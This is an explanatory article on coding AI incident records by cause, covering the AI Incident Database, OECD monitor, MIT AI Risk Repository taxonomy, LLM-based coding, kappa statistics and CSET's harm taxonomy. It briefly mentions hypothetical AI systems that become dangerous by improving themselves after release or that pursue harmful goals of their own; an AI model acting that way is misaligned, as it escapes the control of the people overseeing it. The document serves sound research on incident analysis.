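# Classifying AI Incidents and Risks by Cause

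## What an incident record contains and what coding it by cause means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or something, or comes close to doing so. For example, a robotaxi strikes a cyclist, or police arrest the wrong person based on a facial recognition match. Since the late 2010s, several public projects have collected such events, mostly from news coverage, so that developers and regulators can learn from them as the aviation industry learns from crashes. Researchers have since tried to sort these events by cause. Social scientists call this kind of sorting "coding". A coder, who may be a person or a large language model, follows written rules to assign each record a value from a fixed set of categories. The categories and their definitions make up a taxonomy. How useful a causal code is depends on what the record contains and which of several meanings of "cause"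 the coder uses.

### How an event becomes a record

Most of the causal codings so far draw on the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public online archive that the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor began in late 2018. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he had in mind aviation and nuclear power, which systematically record their failures, while AI companies kept repeating mistakes that nobody had written down in one place. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the archive.

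Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and its *About* page encourages people to do so even when they doubt that the event qualifies. Very few people then decide which events to include. The page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. Its leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next contributor, "Anonymous", with 156.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; second version, 1 October 2026) describes the two steps that the database's editors follow. An editor first enters the source document, such as a news article, court filing or regulator's notice, as a report with its own title, date and full text. The editor then creates an incident record or updates an existing one. The record is a short account in the editor's own words, with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters,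 and fields for the system's developer, its deployer, the parties it harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. Editors can also add a note about any editorial doubts.

None of these fields is for the cause. A cause can enter the record through the wording of the description, or later, when someone applies a taxonomy to the record. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three taxonomies, and the contributors of each are responsible for it.

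One incident may have many reports. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is added to the existing record as another report, as a lawsuit or an apology would be. This keeps one event from being counted several times, though deciding what belongs to one event sometimes takes judgement. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one. Each record counts once, whatever its size, so the share of incidents with a given cause depends on decisions like this one.

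### What qualifies, and what a record claims

Atherton and McGregor define an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. Editors apply a but-for test, under which a system is implicated unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause. A data leak from a company's AI programme does not count as an AI incident if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component played a part.

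An event usually counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. This rule is sensible for an archive of harms, but it leaves the AIID with few cases in which a built-in precaution worked. Such cases would help anyone studying which precautions matter. The editors put hazards that have not yet led to an event in a separate class called issues.

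The guide's most important rule for causal coding is its governing principle that editors record publicly documented allegations without independently judging every factual claim. This is why so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that a title is an editor's summary of what sources support, not a finding of technical causation, and that "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a defect. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, the editors may reclassify or remove the record. So a coder who assigns a cause to an AIID record is coding what journalists, litigants or companies claimed, unless an attached report is an official investigation.

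The archive has grown quickly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from an MIT tracker showing that the archive held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, about four reports per incident. By November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covered 1,600 incidents. But growth in the archive is a poor guide to growth in harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press.

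### Two other collections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort news reports of AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. A commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Among the groups that touch on AI, a small model (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models repeat these steps for each article, and the system uses the most common label. A third model, o3-mini, then uses three of the articles to write a summary and record the type of harm and other details. The system gathers articles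 for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Investigations tend to take months, so their findings about causes may be missing from the original record.

In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Its coverage is broad, with 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas classed as an incident and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts classed as a hazard. Each entry includes a machine-written justification that addresses whether harm occurred and whether AI was involved. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates across databases. This left 6,129 incidents from the OECD and 2,872 from the AIID and a third collection, AIAAIC, combined. A dataset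 that pools all three therefore consists largely of machine-selected news.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that people curate it by hand. AIAAIC covers public controversies as well as incidents, and automation in general as well as AI. Its entries have fields for risk, harm, sector, system and governance. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of security risks in language-model software, draws on both AIAAIC and public databases of software vulnerabilities. It describes the vulnerability entries as engineering text from advisories and patches, and the AIAAIC entries as journalistic. A reporter can write up a deepfake scandal without knowing what was broken, which an engineer has to know to write up a patch.

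The collections also use different definitions of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. The AIID counts near misses as incidents, but under the OECD's definitions an event without actual harm is at most a hazard.

### Risks, harms and causes

An incident record describes something that allegedly happened, while a risk catalogue lists things that might happen, whether or not they ever have. The best-known catalogue is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which according to Allmendinger and colleagues combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Records and catalogues are easy to confuse because researchers often use the same labels for both. Allmendinger and colleagues used the repository's categories to label both incidents and the warnings that companies give investors in filings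 with the US securities regulator, so that they could check whether the warnings matched the events. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could compare, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the event.

Classifying incidents by harm is also different from classifying them by cause. The AIID has two records from Chicago, two days apart in March 2026, of delivery robots reportedly crashing into bus shelters. A harm taxonomy would put both under property damage. A causal taxonomy needs to know why each robot crashed. According to the title of the first record, a Serve Robotics robot failed to detect glass. The title of the second, about a robot from the company Coco, gives no cause, and it would be a guess to assume that this robot missed the glass too. Many labels that look causal, such as "discrimination" or "misinformation", describe the kind of harm but not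 how it came about.

An incident can have causes at different depths. In an invented example, a warehouse robot drives into a worker because its camera software fails to recognise her in a reflective coat that the warehouse introduced a month earlier. The robot's manual calls for a new test whenever work clothing changes, but the site manager skipped it. The software's failure is the proximate cause, the event or decision closest to the harm. The skipped test is a root cause, an earlier condition whose removal would have prevented the harm. An incident can have more than one root cause. In this case, a lower speed limit at that corner might also have prevented the injury.

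Large coding exercises tend to record the causes closest to the harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders gave each incident one primary failure mode, choosing the most proximal when reports described several contributing failures. This rule makes coding consistent, but it leaves earlier failures, such as a skipped test, out of the totals. Finding root causes usually means reconstructing a single event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes this analysis from the search for patterns across many incidents, which needs a common taxonomy, and describes both as at an early stage in AI safety.

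### Failures nobody could prevent and failures somebody could

The warehouse injury is a process failure because a known and available practice would have prevented it if someone had applied it properly. Suppose instead that the manager had run the test and the robot had passed, that the accident came from a combination of fabric and lighting that no known test would have exposed, and that no known safeguard would have stopped the robot in time. The injury would then be a capability gap, a failure that no method known at the time would have prevented. A capability gap calls for research into new methods. More research would do little for a process failure, which calls for applying what people already know through training, inspection or legal liability.

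The software has the same trouble with reflective fabric in both versions of the story. This is a performance limit, meaning that the system cannot do its task reliably. A performance limit is not by itself a capability gap, because somebody chose to put the system to work. Even if nobody could build a camera system that recognises every coat, the injury was a process failure if a fence or a speed limiter would have protected the worker. The definition of a capability gap has to exclude the option of not using the robot at all, since that would prevent any accident and no failure would ever qualify. A failure counts as a capability gap when nobody knew either a way to run the system safely or a test that would have revealed the danger beforehand.

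The words "at the time" matter in these definitions. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against hindsight bias, which they describe as treating a later recall or verdict as though the risk had been obvious on the day. A coder who does this will code capability gaps as process failures. The guide suggests three lenses for looking at incidents (misuse, failure and security), but it defines a "failure" as a harmful output or action contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations, which covers both versions of the warehouse accident.

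### How to tell whether coders agree

Distinctions this fine are only useful if different people apply them in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two coders for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose that two coders read the same 100 incident records and mark each as "process failure" or "other":

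| | B: process failure | B: other |
|---|---|---|
| **A: process failure** | 50 | 10 |
| **A: other** | 20 | 20 |

The coders agree on 70 of the 100 records, so observed agreement is 0.70. Coder A uses "process failure" for 60% of records and coder B for 70%. If each assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "process failure" in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of cases and on "other" in 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, for a total of 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, well below the observed agreement. The correction for chance is larger when one category dominates. If both coders had labeled 90 of the 100 records process failures and agreed on 84 records overall, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.82, and kappa would be only about 0.11.

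Recent language models can reach high kappa scores. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code all of their incidents and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 code a 10% sample. Over three runs, the two models reached a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.73 to 0.80 on whether the harm arose in the system's capabilities, in its interaction with people or in its wider effects on society. On a separate set of 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder reached 0.92 across all the labels. The human check matters more than the comparison between models, because two models from one developer reading the same articles could easily share a mistake that kappa cannot detect. The labels are also fairly easy, and none requires judging whether someone skipped a known precaution. Even so, the two models' agreement on which organisation had deployed the system ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

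## The MIT AI Risk Repository: entity, intent and timing

The coarsest causal coding of AI incidents records only whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after people began using the system. Researchers devised these categories to sort statements about possible harms in the MIT AI Risk Repository, not incidents. Simon Mylius, a researcher in AI governance, later used a language model to apply them to the records of the AIID. The categories work tolerably well on the literature. On real events, they separate deliberate misuse from accidents but give little information about why an accident happened.

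### How the catalogue came together

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) set out to reconcile the many lists of AI risks published by academics, companies and governments. The lists overlapped but did not share a vocabulary. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a model leaking its training data in one list and to freedom from government surveillance in another.

The team, led from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched academic databases in April 2024 for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. Together with citation searches and suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. Two team members screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the documents most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when they were no longer finding relevant documents,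 read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended another 122, of which the team accepted 31, for a total of 74. The team left out documents in languages other than English and documents about a single sector, country or type of risk, such as a classification of failures in medical AI.

Five authors then copied each framework's risk categories and subcategories into a database, keeping the original wording. This produced the repository's 1,725 entries. An entry can be as broad as "privacy risks" or as narrow as a model leaking sensitive information, and a framework that lists both contributes two entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 entries, so the collection more than doubled in sixteen months.

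Slattery and colleagues sort the entries using two taxonomies because the frameworks they had collected were of two kinds. Some described broad conditions under which AI becomes harmful, and others listed specific harms without exploring their causes. The domain taxonomy covers the type of hazard or harm. It has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The causal taxonomy covers how, when and why a risk arises.

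### From eight pathways to three variables

The causal taxonomy started from an existing scheme, "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Slattery and colleagues chose it from among the frameworks in their collection because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited, and defined its categories well enough to use. Yampolskiy asked when an AI system might become dangerous and what would make it so, and arranged the answers in a grid of eight paths:

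| | External cause: on purpose | External cause: by mistake | External cause: environment | Internal cause: independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | A | C | E | G |
| **After deployment** | B | D | F | H |

Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under path B. A system that became dangerous after release by repeatedly improving itself would fall under path H.

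The team used this grid to code a sample of entries, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and tried again with a new sample. After three rounds the categories stopped changing. According to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that documents these revisions, the team began by splitting Yampolskiy's causes into two variables: whether the cause lay inside or outside the system, and intent. The first variable became "entity" in the final version, which dropped the separate category for the environment. Yampolskiy distinguished purpose from mistake only for causes outside the system, but the split also lets coders mark an AI system's own action as intentional.

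These are the definitions in the 2026 article, with the share of coded entries that received each value:

| Variable | Value | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "the risk is caused by a decision or action made by humans" | 38% |
| | AI | "the risk is caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" | 42% |
| | Other | "the risk arises from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone", or the source leaves the cause unclear | 21% |
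| Intent | Intentional | "the risk occurs due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
| | Unintentional | "the risk occurs due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
| | Other | "the risk is presented as occurring without clearly specifying the intentionality" | about 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | "the risk occurs before the AI is deployed" | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | "the risk occurs after the AI model has been trained and deployed" | 62% |
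| | Other | "the risk occurs across both pre- and post-deployment phases", or the source gives no clear time | 25% |

Each entry gets one value per variable. The shares are out of the 1,480 entries that the team could code, and the entity shares add up to slightly over 100% because of rounding. Most of the remaining entries were too vague to code or did not describe a risk. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

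The definition of the "other" value for entity has changed. The 2024 preprint defined it as some other or ambiguous reason, and the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still does. The 2026 article adds risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI. This is an improvement, since many accidents happen this way, such as when a driver trusts a driver-assistance system further than its makers intended. But few of the frameworks in the collection discuss such interactions explicitly, so most of the 21% probably consists of ambiguous cases.

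### Coding the wording

Three authors coded the entries. One person coded each entry, and the team discussed cases where this seemed useful. The coders recorded the cause as the source's wording presented it and avoided inferring what its authors meant. If a source described a risk as arising both before and after deployment, the coder coded its timing as "other".

Nobody coded the same entries twice, so the repository has no kappa. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they have not tested whether people outside the team could apply the categories reliably. The article reports some agreement figures, such as the two screeners agreeing on 21 of 23 documents in a calibration exercise, but these concern which documents to include, not the causal codes.

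Coding risks by their wording has a drawback, which the team points out in the preprint. People who write about bias usually hold developers responsible for it, but they often write that "the model generates" something, so a coder who follows the wording records AI as the cause. The effect shows up in the subdomain results in the April 2025 edition of the preprint. Coders attributed 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI and 15% to humans. For false or misleading information, the figures were 90% and 2%. Yet people choose the training data and decide when a model is good enough to release. So the 42% of entries with AI as the cause partly reflects the habit of making the model the subject of the verb.

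### Shares of statements

The percentages of entries that attribute risks to AI (42%) and to humans (38%) show what people have written about, not where AI risk comes from. Some frameworks divide the subject more finely than others, and one that lists forty kinds of risk counts forty times as much as one that lists a single kind. The repository has no information on how likely or severe any of the risks are, so an entry about something that happens every day counts the same as an entry about something that has never happened.

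This is true even when a framework draws on real events. Two of the nine frameworks added to the repository in December 2025 are based on collections of incidents, one with 499 cases involving generative AI and the other with 135 involving chatbots. The repository records each of their categories as one entry, regardless of how many cases it covers.

The shares do show which kinds of risk the literature describes most often. In the preprint, the most frequent combinations of all three variables are humans causing harm intentionally after deployment, at 18% of entries, and AI systems causing harm unintentionally after deployment, at 15%. These are the two standard accounts of AI risk, in which somebody misuses a finished system or the system malfunctions. Humans causing harm unintentionally before deployment, a category that would include careless developers, account for only 4%. Governance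 failure, meaning weak regulation and oversight, is the one subdomain in which pre-deployment is the most common timing, at 41%. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on deployed systems may leave too little attention for threats from development, but they add that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover.

Elsewhere, the article less carefully suggests that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to target interventions, with training requirements for risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI. The shares of risks in each category cannot support this. A risk coded "AI" because of how a sentence was worded may well need a change in what people do, and the article itself notes that many "AI risks" call for human intervention during design, development or governance.

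### From statements to events

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the variables made the jump to incidents. He was then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and built a tool that sends the AIID's reports on each incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. The model answers in two steps:

1. It summarises the incident, identifies the harms that the reports describe, and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal codes.
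2. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each harm, using a scale adapted from the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington.

The tool stores a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace mistakes. It also gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough information. The results appear in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and the company Arcola AI now runs the tracker's pipeline.

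The second request, which produces the severity ratings, contains only structured information about the harms because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings. The causal codes come from the first request, in which the model sees the full reports, commentary included. If commentary can sway a severity rating, it can presumably also sway a judgement about who was to blame. Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He gave no such figure for entity, intent or timing.

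The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows the results of an earlier run, which covered 988 incidents:

| Variable | Value | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97% |
| | Pre-deployment | 22 | 2% |
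| | Other | 8 | 1% |

The "other" values make up between a fifth and a third of entries on each variable in the literature, but only about 1% here. This is partly because news stories are more specific than risk frameworks. However, many incidents involve a person and a system failing together, and the model nearly always attributed these to one or the other. The instructions that the AI Incident Database publishes with the results use the older definition of "other", which does not mention interaction, so they did little to steer the model toward that value.

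The model coded 416 incidents as intentional, but only 281 as caused by humans and 8 as caused by something else. Even if all 289 of those were intentional, at least 127 other incidents must be coded as both intentional and caused by AI. It is unlikely that 127 AI systems set out to do harm. More plausibly, the two codes refer to different parties, with an AI system doing the harmful thing and a person behind it wanting it done. The definitions allow this because the definition of intent does not specify whose goal counts, and the preprint's own example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive. The combination of "AI" and "intentional" could therefore cover cases as different as a fraud, a surveillance system working as its owner wished, and a system that pursued a harmful goal of its own.

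The tracker's current charts cover a larger set of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of them are intentional and only 2% are pre-deployment. The largest domain is malicious actors, where the great majority of incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

The increase in the intentional share from 42% to about half does not show that malicious use rose. Deepfake scams are easy for journalists to recognise, and the AIID's editors sometimes search for them, as Atherton did with the election videos in Kosovo. The model and its instructions may also have changed between the two runs, and the published totals do not separate that effect from a change in the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the patterns as indicative, pending further analysis.

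### A validation study with ten incidents

All of these figures depend on a language model correctly classifying incidents from news reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study, but the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot.

The team chose ten incidents from the AIID: one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, which were discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety, failures and limitations. It does not say how it chose among the incidents within a domain. The sample covers every domain but does not reflect how common each one is in the archive. Human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm together made up about 4% of incidents in the earlier run, but two of the ten in the pilot.

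Two reviewers with a background in AI research read the raw reports for each incident and filled in a survey, following the same instructions as the language model. They were to rely only on the reports, not on prior knowledge of the case. The team measured how often the reviewers' initial answers agreed and used this as the human baseline. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on one consensus label for each rating. The team compared these labels with those of eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

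For categories without a natural order, the team counted exact matches. For ordered scales it also used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so that a rating three steps off costs nine times as much as a rating one step off. With the original instructions, the results were as follows:

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Main measure | Models against the consensus, compared with the two reviewers against each other |
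|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity (ten types of harm per incident) | 100 | Weighted kappa | Several models higher, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 furthest ahead |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | Weighted kappa | Much lower; four of the eight models scored below zero |
| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most about level; Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly higher |
| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Some models lower, by about one incident |
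| Entity, intent and timing | 30 | Exact match | All eight models comfortably higher |

The two reviewers reached a weighted kappa of only 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers from minimal to unacceptable risk. Because the reviewers often disagreed on severity, a model that matches this human baseline has met a low standard.

The models were clearly weak at rating risk levels, so the team rewrote that part of the instructions and left the instructions for entity, intent and timing unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning for their ratings, especially where they differed from the consensus, and proposed five clarifications. The team tested each one separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent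 model, giving the same answer across three runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. The team plans to recode the whole archive with an updated model and the revised instructions.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the causal variables the least difficult of the five tasks because all eight models beat the baseline on them. This result is weaker than it sounds for several reasons.

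One problem with counting exact matches is that some occur by chance. Two coders assigning codes at random, in the proportions of the earlier run, would agree on entity in 58% of cases, on intent in 50% and on timing in 94%, an average of 67%. The ten pilot incidents probably had a different mix of entity and intent, since the team picked them by domain, but the mix for timing was probably almost as lopsided. The timing ratings, a third of the thirty causal ratings, were therefore easy to match by chance for both the models and the reviewers. Kappa would have corrected for chance agreement.

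The baseline is also easier to beat than it looks, because the team compared each model with the consensus but each reviewer with the other reviewer. If a question has two possible answers, and each reviewer gives what will become the consensus answer 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, the reviewers are both right or both wrong in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A model as good as either of them would match the consensus 80% of the time and seem to beat the human baseline by 12 percentage points. It would be fairer to score the model against each reviewer's original answers.

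The sample is also small. If a model matches the consensus on 8 incidents out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 49% to 94%. The lower end is no better than tossing a coin on a question with two answers, and a coin would match on 8 or more out of 10 about once in eighteen tries. Even 10 matches out of 10 would only put the true rate above roughly 72%. With 80 matches out of 100, the interval would run from 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to be useful. The thirty causal ratings do not solve the problem, because they answer three questions about the same ten incidents, and an article that misleads a model on one question may mislead it on the others.

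The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its sample is small, and it treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. It also acknowledges that it developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them. With eight models and six sets of changes to choose from, some combination was likely to do well on ten cases. The team plans to reserve a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks. So far, the pilot shows that current models can apply these categories roughly as people do, but it does not give a usable error rate for the published totals.

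### What the variables can and cannot separate

Even if the models coded every incident perfectly, intent would reveal more about causes than entity or timing. Fraud with a cloned voice and a robot colliding with a bus shelter need different responses, and intent will usually distinguish them. It is useful to know that about half of the recorded incidents are deliberate, subject to the caveats above about how incidents get into the archive. The definition of intent becomes awkward when somebody foresees a harm without wanting it. A hospital may adopt a screening tool knowing that it misses a few cancers in every thousand scans. A missed cancer is then an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it is intentional under the definition, though hardly anyone would describe it that way.

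Entity is less informative. The definition used in the tracker's coding gives the human actions as "choosing poor training data, intentional malicious design, or improper use". The people responsible could include careless or malicious developers and careless or malicious users. Combining entity with intent separates the malicious from the careless, but it still groups careless developers with careless users, even though the remedy for the developers is better engineering practice and for the users perhaps better training or a clearer manual.

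The "AI" value has a bigger problem, which is that it ends the inquiry at the proximate cause. The two versions of the warehouse accident in the previous section, one with the required test skipped and one with it passed, show how. Here is how a coder would probably classify both, along with two other invented events:

| Event | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a director's voice and persuades an employee to transfer money | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
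| A bank's staff use a loan-scoring model on customers it was never designed for | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| A robot hits a worker after the manager skipped a required test | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| A robot hits a worker after passing every known test | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |

The last two rows, a process failure and a capability gap, have identical codes. The 71% of incidents with AI as the entity will include both kinds, along with systems that nobody should have released, in unknown proportions. The domain taxonomy does not separate them either, because its subdomain for lack of capability or robustness covers any system that performs unreliably. That subdomain was the largest in the earlier run, with 253 incidents.

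A coder might choose "human" for the skipped test if the reports emphasised the manager, so the code depends on which reports the record contains. The first news story will probably be about a robot hitting a worker, and the skipped test may emerge only in a later inspection or lawsuit. The code for the same accident could then change from "AI" to "human".

Timing is the least informative of the three variables, at least for incidents. The AIID includes only harms and near harms, and most of these happen once a system is in use, though a prototype car could injure someone on a test track. The 97% post-deployment figure is therefore close to what the inclusion rule guarantees, and it doesn't show when the underlying faults arose. The bank's loan model may have lacked a warning about its limits since its developers finished it, and the warehouse robot's fault may date from its training data.

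The examples given with the definitions include, under pre-deployment, model vulnerabilities caused by coding errors. A coder who followed this example closely would date each malfunction by the origin of the flaw, and would mark a large share of them as pre-deployment. The language model evidently dated the harm instead. Both readings fit the written rules, but they would give opposite results for the same archive. Slattery and colleagues suggest in the preprint that several stages might work better than a division into before and after deployment. More stages would help only if the coder also had to date the decision or omission that allowed the harm, and most news reports do not include that date.

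## CSET's harm taxonomy and its six mechanisms of harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has coded AIID records in three rounds. Georgetown students coded the first in 2021. CSET annotators coded the second between 2022 and 2024, using a taxonomy that records whether an AI system contributed to a harm, but not why the system failed. In the third, Mia Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) sorted incidents by how the harm came about. Its largest category, AI failure, comes closest to a causal finding, but the category does not separate process failures from capability gaps.

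### What counts as an AI harm

CSET published its definition of AI harm after about a year of annotating incidents. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place, that experienced the harm;
2. a harm event, meaning that harm occurred, or a harm issue, meaning that it did not but reasonably could have;
3. a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour;
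4. an AI system.

An event that is missing even one of these elements is not an AI harm, even if the AIID has a record of it. The fourth element excludes a lot of older software, because CSET's definition of AI covers machine learning and similar techniques but not statistical or rule-based algorithms. For decades, for example, a popular formula for estimating kidney function included a multiplier for race, which understated the risk to Black patients. This does not count as an AI harm because the formula falls outside CSET's definition of AI.

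Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is something a third party can observe and verify, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Intangible harm, such as distress or discrimination, usually has to be inferred from its effects. They separated the two because annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. For example, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

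For tangible harm, annotators also record whether the harm happened, nearly happened, or only could have happened. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, this is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue. Annotators do not make these distinctions for intangible harm because news reports rarely contain enough detail. They code only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

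The third element, the direct link, is the part of the taxonomy closest to a question about causes. It resembles the but-for test that the AIID's editors apply, but a harm also qualifies if it would not have happened had the system behaved differently. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train's AI functions played no part, so this was not an AI harm. The death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018 was an AI harm. The car's software detected her late because it had difficulty recognising people who crossed the road away from a crossing.

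CSET calls the events between a system's deployment and the harm the "chain of harm". Because the chain starts at deployment, a test that a developer skipped a year earlier is not part of it. The Arizona crash would have the same direct link whether Uber's engineers knew of no reliable way to recognise such pedestrians or knew of one and did not use it.

### How annotators coded an incident

The second edition of the taxonomy breaks the definition down into small questions, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists. For tangible harm, an annotator has to do the following:

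1. Answer eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, whether anyone had deployed or sold it, and whether the event was a test.
2. Record whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred or could have occurred.
3. Record whether an AI system was involved (yes, no or maybe).
4. Record whether "the technology" has a direct and clear link to the outcome (yes, no or maybe).
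5. Record whether a specific victim exists whom somebody could in principle identify.
6. Combine the answers into an overall level of AI tangible harm.

A similar set of questions covers intangible harm, for which the victims need only be a group with a shared characteristic.

The definition of "yes" in the fourth step is looser than the framework's test. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm *would* not have occurred without the system's behaviour, but annotators can answer "yes" if it *may* not have occurred had the technology acted differently. The looser wording is probably more realistic for people working from news stories. Paeth and colleagues point out that any such link is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which may be impossible to know. They expect some uncertainty to remain even with mandatory reporting, because developers' logs can be incomplete, corrupted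 or lost.

Both versions of the warehouse accident would get the same answers at every step, and no later field in the second edition records whether the manager ran the required test.

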